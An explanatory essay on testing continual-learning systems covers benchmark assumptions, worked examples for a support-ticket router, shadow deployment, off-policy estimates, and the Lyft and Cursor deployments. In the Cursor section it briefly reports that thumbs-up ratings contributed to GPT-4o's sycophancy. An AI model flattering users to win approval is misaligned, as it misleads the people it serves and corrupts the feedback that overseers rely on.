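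Exploitable Poker contains real concept drift if the input is only the cards and bets. A large bet with a strong hand wins money from an opponent who always calls, but may make a more cautious opponent fold. The five stages use three types of opponent, two of which return, so the non-backtracking assumption doesn't hold. The number of possible hands is very large, but the opponents follow fixed rules and the benchmark deals the same hands in every run.

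Asawa and colleagues use such changes to divide gain into stability and plasticity. Gain on the first instance of each stage counts as stability, because the agent has only earlier experience to use, and gain on later instances counts as plasticity. In poker, stability therefore depends on five hands out of 120, and the agent has no experience at all before the first of them. Stability will be small even for an agent with a perfect memory, because so few instances count towards it. To measure retention, an evaluator should compare the agent's results over the whole of a returning stage with its results in the first encounter with the same opponent.

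Criterion stationarity holds throughout the benchmark because none of the six tasks changes its reward rule. Database Exploration always rewards correct answers reached with few queries, and poker always rewards money won. Relaxing this assumption would not require new data. For instance, the scorer could stop penalizing queries after question 20 and count only correct answers. A good agent would then start checking everything, but one that had learned to save queries might keep taking unnecessary risks.

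EBR-bench holds even more constant, since every playthrough covers the first five days of the same game, with the same 21 objectives and rules. It is almost a finite world with a fixed goal, although the agent has to discover which objectives count. Epoch removed the powerful card for entire runs, so this change doesn't test adaptation. Removing it after the fifth playthrough would show whether an agent abandons a strategy that has stopped working.

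The benchmark in *MetaClaw* (2026) comes closer to a changing workplace. It simulates 44 working days with 934 questions, under policies that change through user feedback, and the agent learns how it did in the previous round. An evaluator using it for a case like the refund policy should count how many later rules reverse an earlier one, because a rule that only adds a requirement leaves the agent's old notes correct.

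### If the ticket router were an agent

The firm could learn something from the database migration about how an agent might handle the new refund policy, especially if it looked only at questions about electronics prices. But an agent in that test can inspect the database and find the new column, whereas a refund request gives no sign of the new policy. *AGENTCL* contrasts useful experience with experience that may not apply. The danger in month 4 is different, because the agent's notes on refunds would be closely related to the next request and still wrong. Practice at a board game with fixed rules would not prepare the firm for this at all.

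The gap is smaller for new products. The second project in Codebase Adaptation and the later studies in Cohort Studies require some old skills on unfamiliar material, much as tickets about the mobile app do. Replaying the same five days would not test this. Neither *Continual Learning Bench* nor EBR-bench would show what happens in month 8, when mistakes on urgent tickets carry a heavier penalty, because neither changes its scoring during a run.

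The largest difference is volume. If a ticket and its correction take up 300 tokens, a month's 10,000 tickets come to 3 million. A context of a million tokens would hold about 3,300 tickets, or ten days' work. Plain ICL did well on tasks with at most 120 instances, where it could usually keep everything in context. At the ticket firm, it would helpfully lose the old refund policy within ten days of the change, but it would also lose January's questions about annual statements long before the next January. The longer test in *Continual Learning Exam* would not show how plain ICL handles this volume, because each of its 120 sequences of work assignments has only five levels.

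The firm should therefore run the agent on its own dated tickets, with and without memory, and calculate gain separately for refund requests. Suppose the agent without memory sends half of the month 4 refund requests to the right queue, while the agent with memory follows its old notes and gets only 10% right. On all other tickets, memory raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. Refund requests are a tenth of the total, so the overall gain is:

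0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.40) = 0.05

Memory appears to help by five percentage points, even though it causes 400 more mistakes on refund requests in one month. In a third run, staff could delete the old refund notes on the day of the change. This would show how many of those mistakes the firm could avoid without replacing the agent.

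## Checking benchmark results against deployed systems

Whether the ticket firm prefers a classifier or an agent, it should check the choice on its own tickets before trusting a benchmark's ranking. The check has four steps:

1. Replay last year's records in date order, giving the candidate only the tickets and labels that existed at each point.
2. Put the same records through a frozen model and through a model that the firm retrains from scratch every month.
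3. Run the candidate beside the live system for a month, storing its answers without acting on them.
4. Sort all the errors by what had changed.

### Replaying records against simpler systems

Comparing an updated model with a frozen one measures how much updating helps. Full retraining is a harder baseline to beat, and Verwimp and colleagues describe retraining from scratch on all old and new data as current industry practice. They object to the waste, since training a recent large model can take more than 10,000 GPU-days, but a classifier for 120,000 short tickets needs only a tiny fraction of that.

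Joint training, the usual upper limit, can do badly when correct labels change. Suppose the firm retrains each month on every ticket since January, using the labels that staff recorded at the time. After month 5, the records contain 3,000 refund requests labeled Billing and 2,000 labeled Retention. A classifier that doesn't receive the date as input will choose the more common label, so in month 6 it still sends refund requests to Billing. The two counts are equal at the end of month 6, and Retention is the more common label only at the end of month 7. The firm should therefore run full retraining twice, once with the stored labels and once with corrected ones.

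Hypothetical results for month 6, when the mobile app comes out, show why the errors need sorting. In this example, the candidate trains mainly on recent tickets.

| System | Errors on 1,000 refund requests | Errors on 1,000 app tickets | Errors on 8,000 other tickets | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen since January | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Full retraining, stored labels | 1,000 | 600 | 560 | 2,160 |
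| Full retraining, corrected labels | 100 | 600 | 560 | 1,260 |
| Candidate | 100 | 600 | 720 | 1,420 |

The candidate makes 41% fewer errors than the frozen model and 34% fewer than full retraining with stored labels. But its whole advantage over full retraining comes from the refund requests, and staff could get the same improvement by correcting the old labels before retraining. With those labels corrected, the candidate makes 13% more errors than full retraining. All the systems do equally well on tickets about the app, because none has been trained on one yet.

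Sorting also exposes small losses on common cases. Verwimp and colleagues describe work by Dingliwal and colleagues (2023), who adapted speech recognition to rare words such as family names and medical terms. Recognition of those words improved greatly, but recognition of other words got worse. The rare words made up less than 1% of the text. If they made up exactly 1%, a loss of about 0.3 percentage points on all other words would cancel a gain of 30 points on the rare ones.

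### Finding out what changed

To sort errors by cause, an evaluator needs to know when conditions changed, and grouping errors by calendar month is not always the most useful way to capture this. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes factory tools that wear continuously and then change abruptly at maintenance. Each new lot of material can also cause a sudden shift. A model that has adapted to a worn tool may be wrong just after technicians replace the tool, while a model frozen after the previous replacement may be right again. Monthly averages would mix results from worn and new tools, so the evaluator should group errors by time since maintenance.

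On 1 October 2015, the United States replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10, which is far more detailed and often records, for example, which side of the body is injured. The switch changed the labels for models that predict diagnosis codes, but only the inputs for models that use past codes to predict whether a patient will return to hospital. The same event can therefore break different assumptions for two models in one hospital. An evaluator replaying records across that date can map both sets of codes to broader shared groups and report separately on diagnoses that do not map cleanly. Otherwise, a jump in the recorded frequency of a disease may reflect only the new codes.

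Some companies should not collect the records they would need for a replay. Verwimp and colleagues recount a 2022 press report that a robot vacuum cleaner had sent pictures from people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its maker for labeling and training. A company that keeps such pictures on the device would have to run the frozen model and the candidate there and collect only the scores.

### Running the candidate beside the live system

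A candidate can do better in a replay than on live tickets because a stored ticket may include information added after the customer wrote, such as the name of the employee who resolved it. The candidate can use that name to choose the right queue in the replay, but may fail in use because a new ticket doesn't include it. Running on live tickets also tests whether the candidate answers quickly enough and what it does when a customer's account record is missing.

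Staff don't have to check all 10,000 tickets from the month. If both systems choose the same queue, the ticket can't affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 600 tickets, and that the candidate is right on 330, the live system on 210 and neither on 60. The difference in accuracy is:

(330 − 210) / 10,000 = 1.2 percentage points

The margin of error is about 1.96 · √(330 + 210) / 10,000, or 0.5 percentage points, so the candidate's lead is unlikely to be luck. Staff should judge the 600 tickets without knowing which system gave which answer. They should also check a random sample of the other 9,400, because both systems can give the same wrong answer.

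The firm should write down what counts as a pass before the month begins. In the manufacturing design, a new model must pass a backtest (a replay of past data) before it goes into use. The paper also lists a deterministic fallback (fixed rules that take over from the model) among the features that general tools for managing models lack. The ticket firm's fallback could be the previous month's classifier.

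### Bosch's machines and scanned rooms

Industrial results can make continual learning look very useful. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning methods for predicting from sensor data when a machine will need attention. It used five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The model has to learn from each new configuration that enters production and keep working for older ones still in operation. The tests combined continual learning with robust optimization, which guards against unfavourable cases instead of aiming only for the best average. Cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the baselines.

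Feuerriegel treats this as a domain-incremental problem. The finite world assumption fails because new configurations keep arriving. Non-backtracking is doubtful because machines that are still running can go on producing data. In Feuerriegel's formulation, neither the objective nor the definition of a fault changes, but correct answers still could. If a certain vibration is normal in one configuration and a warning in another, a model that doesn't know the configuration faces real concept drift.

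The size of the saving depends on the comparison. The baselines listed in the abstract include fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. The separate models cannot forget one another's configurations, so the advantage over them probably comes from something the configurations share. The abstract does not list full retraining, which Feuerriegel considers often infeasible in high-volume manufacturing because machines generate too much data to keep. The 40% figure is relevant to a factory in that position, but a company that keeps its data can't infer from it that continual learning would beat full retraining. The ticket firm's candidate, for example, made 41% fewer errors than the frozen model but did worse than retraining with corrected labels.

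A test on three-dimensional scans gave a much less encouraging result. *Is Continual Learning Ready for Real-world Challenges?* (Kontogianni, Yue and colleagues, 2024) argues that continual learning is still rarely used in practice because the usual tests don't resemble real problems. It introduces a harder test, OCL-3DSS, in which a model labels every point in a scan as wall, chair, table and so on. Earlier tests of this kind trained a model on most classes at once and then added a few more, in one case adding a single class after the first 19. OCL-3DSS starts from random weights and adds one class at a time, with a single pass over each task's data.

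The largest indoor dataset used, ScanNet, has about 1,200 training scenes and 20 classes. The table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes seen so far. MAS, like EWC, penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier.

| Method | Share of data stored | After 3 classes | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | 24.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
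| MAS | None | 33.7 | 22.6 | 10.8 | 4.9 |
| LwF | None | 41.2 | 34.1 | 17.4 | 7.8 |
| Replay, 50 scenes per class | 4.1% | 29.6 | 30.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Replay, 400 scenes per class | 32.8% | 43.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Joint training | All | | | | 66.4 |

LwF is almost 12 points ahead of replay with the smaller memory after three classes, but 9 points behind it after 20. Someone who used a three-class test to choose between them for a household robot would have chosen the wrong method.

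The dataset matters as much as the length. On SemanticKITTI, a set of street scans, LwF reached 49.1% after nine classes, close to the 52.5% of the best replay run. On S3DIS, a set of scanned rooms, it reached only 6.4% after 12 classes, compared with 16.5% for replay with half the data in memory and 65.4% for joint training. Kontogianni and colleagues point out that most of SemanticKITTI's classes appear in every scene. A model that still sees roads and buildings can keep matching its earlier answers for them, even if nobody labels them any more.

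Much of the failure comes from never learning classes, rather than forgetting them. On ScanNet, LwF learned walls and floors, which are in nearly every room, and then scored zero on each later class even immediately after training on it. The comparison with joint training is also uneven. Joint training went over the scenes 25 times with all the labels present, whereas the stream gave the labels of a common class such as "wall" only about once. A run with one pass over the shuffled scenes and all their labels would show how much of the gap comes from the order of the classes and how much from too little training.

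OCL-3DSS is more realistic than its predecessors because it uses a single pass over the data and a longer sequence of tasks, but it still rearranges public research data. A company training a robot is unlikely to label every wall before labeling any floor. Kontogianni and colleagues acknowledge that starting from random weights may seem less realistic, but say it allows a longer sequence of tasks.

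The two studies do not contradict each other. On ScanNet, the best replay run scored about a hundred times as high as fine-tuning. It also covered only 63% of the distance from fine-tuning to joint training:

(42.1 − 0.4) / (66.4 − 0.4) = 0.63

Replay would have looked very successful on OCL-3DSS if it had been compared only with fine-tuning. Kontogianni and colleagues regard replay as a practical solution that avoids the real problem, since it amounts to another form of joint training, but that objection doesn't matter to a developer who has enough storage.

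### How a deployed model changes its own data

In every benchmark made from a finished dataset, the next input does not depend on the model's earlier answers, but a deployed model can change the inputs it later receives. Behdin and colleagues list this first among four ways in which the world changes after a system is deployed. The other three are new goals, situations that training did not cover, and outside changes such as seasons and ageing hardware. New goals break criterion stationarity and new situations break the finite world assumption, but none of the five assumptions that Lesort and colleagues list deals directly with changes that the learner causes.

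The ticket router can distort its own labels. Suppose it misroutes 1,000 of 10,000 tickets, and staff notice only half of the mistakes because they tend to accept the queue they are shown. The records then contain 500 wrong labels, all of which agree with the router. The router scores 95% on these records, although its true accuracy is 90%. A perfect replacement would disagree with the 500 wrong labels, so it would also score 95%. If staff noticed fewer than half of the mistakes, the current router would score higher than a perfect one. The next update would also train on the wrong labels. To prevent this, the firm can have staff label a random sample of tickets each month without seeing the router's choice.

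Missing outcomes are a harder problem. Like the driving logs in *ContinualDrive*, a recommendation system's log shows only what followed the choices it actually made. Running a candidate in the background doesn't help, because nobody can accept a suggestion that never appears. One solution is to let the live system choose at random in a small share of cases and record the probability of each choice. If μ(a|x) is the probability that the live system shows a in situation x, and π(a|x) the probability that the candidate would, the candidate's expected reward is approximately:

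(1/n) · Σ_{i=1..n} [π(a_i|x_i) / μ(a_i|x_i)] · r_i

Suppose the live system shows option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, and the candidate would always show B. In 1,000 cases, users see B 100 times and accept it 40 times. Each acceptance counts ten times, so the candidate's estimated acceptance rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. This estimate depends on only 100 cases, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If the live system had never shown B, the log would contain no information about how users respond to B.

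This formula accounts only for the immediate response to a choice, not for how the choice changes later situations, as when a recommendation gradually changes what a person likes. To measure those later effects, an evaluator has to let the candidate act.

### Two products that learn in use

Lyft's system for matching riders with drivers is hard to evaluate because every match moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the matches that are possible later. Behdin and colleagues describe the 2021 system as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to keep learning from its results after release. Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, in which two policies take turns, because splitting riders into two groups would make the groups compete for the same drivers. Each policy still starts with the drivers where the other left them, so an evaluator may need to discard the first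 part of every turn.

Azagirre and colleagues (2024) report that Lyft's system adds millions of rides and over $30 million in revenue a year. These figures come from switchback tests, which makes them more credible than a year-over-year comparison would be. But the tests compared the whole new system with the old one, so they don't isolate the value of continual updates. To measure that, Lyft would have had to run the same algorithm with learning switched off.

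Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits, updates much faster. It learns by a policy gradient method, which makes a suggestion more likely if the response to it was better than expected. Behdin and colleagues cite the rate at which users accept suggestions as the kind of feedback coding assistants can measure. The method needs responses to the current version, because responses to an earlier one no longer give an accurate direction for the update. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects data and trains the next every one and a half to two hours. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle includes 25 to 33 million requests, more than the number of tickets the ticket firm would receive in 200 years.

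Cursor's own report, by Jackson and colleagues (2025), claims 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Taken together, these figures mean that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, if the 28% is a relative increase and programmers did the same amount of work:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

The benefit to users is then mostly fewer interruptions, which is worth having but is different from more useful code. Behdin and colleagues present the result as an example of what a system gains if it never stops learning. The figures can't establish this without comparing updates every two hours with weekly or monthly updates by the same method. Acceptance is also an immediate reaction, like the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Cursor or a customer could check it against a later result, such as whether the accepted code is still in the project after a week.

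### Continual updates or frozen releases

Behdin and colleagues argue from cases like these that many systems should keep learning after release. They consider reinforcement learning in what they call measurable deployment, where a limited system still receives a reward. They use a definition from Abel and colleagues (2023), in which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. If no policy within reach is best in every situation that may arise, an agent that stops learning misses improvements the reward would have made possible.

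Behdin and colleagues call the usual alternative to continual learning "train-then-fix". Developers train a policy, freeze it and retrain it once it has deteriorated enough, so performance falls slowly and jumps back up at each retraining. The paper draws this pattern beside a steadier line for an agent that decides for itself when to update, but the drawing illustrates what the researchers expect and contains no measurements. They also simulate a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while a continual learner keeps working. The simulation shows that some updating is necessary when friction changes, but it doesn't compare continual updates with a monthly release.

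The main argument for frozen releases is that they are easier to test. Developers can examine a fixed version for as long as they need, list its failures and estimate its limits before anyone relies on it. A system that changes every two hours is no longer the same system by the end of a week-long test. Its reward signal may also be late, rare or wrong. For example, a robot can learn the wrong behavior because of a damaged sensor, and freezing the robot would at least prevent that.

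Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because it gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in. They accept that their argument applies only where the reward is trustworthy. They recommend monitoring a learning system constantly, introducing changes during development to test how it responds, and keeping a fallback policy ready. They grant that periodic retraining is a legitimate form of learning, but object that people decide when it happens.

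The reply is convincing against a version that stays in use for years, but weaker against frequent frozen releases, which also adapt to change and can each be tested. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, recommends a cycle of this kind, in which developers log successes, failures and human takeovers, identify what the system lacks and collect data on it. They then update the model offline, validate it and release it only if it passes. Changes to a model's weights also require version control and regression tests, which check that old abilities still work.

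Testing updates before deployment reduces risk but adds delay. Suppose the ticket firm could update its classifier immediately or test each update for a week first. Just after the refund policy changes, a week's delay would misroute about 250 refund requests. A bad update that lowers accuracy by ten percentage points would also misroute about 250 tickets if the firm took a week to notice. With these numbers, testing is better if bad updates are more common than urgent changes and the test would catch them. The firm has perhaps one or two urgent changes a year and twelve updates, so it should normally test. When management changes the refund policy on a known date, the firm can add a temporary rule that sends refund requests to Retention while the test runs.

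Behdin and colleagues decide whether a system should learn continually by asking whether it still receives feedback after release, whether its performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. The ticket firm would answer yes to the first two questions. But its retraining is cheap, and monthly releases are frequent enough for most of the year, so by this test it can keep them. Cursor might answer yes to all three.

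### Whether benchmark rankings carry over

A good way to test whether benchmarks predict results in use is to rank the same methods on a benchmark and in a working system, then compare the rankings. The results from Bosch, Lyft and Cursor don't include this comparison. Bosch's data gives a ranking for one industrial problem, and the figures from Lyft and Cursor each cover only that company's product. OCL-3DSS compares several methods, but on research scans.

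The closest evidence comes from studies that change one part of a test at a time, and it is mixed. On CLEAR, testing on the next period instead of a random split lowered the scores but hardly changed the order of the methods. In *ContinualDrive*, a lower error on recorded journeys did not mean better driving in a simulator. In OCL-3DSS, LwF and replay with a small memory swapped places in the ranking between three and 20 classes. Rankings seem to change less when the test data changes slightly than when the stream is much longer or the system's actions have consequences. This is a tentative reading of three studies, none of which tracked the methods in live use.

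Public benchmarks also leave out some changes that matter in factories. *InCLAD* (2026) tests systems that detect defects in pictures of industrial products, and finds that results depend on the structure of the stream as well as on the detector. Its tasks put different components and datasets in sequence, but the paper acknowledges that they omit new inspection hardware, evolving quality standards and long-term drift in the labels. If a factory decides that a scratch it used to accept is now a defect, the correct label changes for the same picture, and a ranking from *InCLAD* gives no direct evidence about which method would adjust fastest.

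Companies rarely produce the missing evidence because they release only the winning method and never learn how the others would have done. The ticket firm could produce some at little cost by running five methods in the background instead of one. Each would receive the same live tickets and update on its own schedule. The firm would then compare how the methods rank on live tickets with how they rank on Split CIFAR-100 or in its own replay. With five methods, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 120, compared with one time in six for three methods. The firm could use the result to decide whether to skip the shadow month next year for methods that do badly in the replay, but the result would not settle the matter for robots or recommendation systems.
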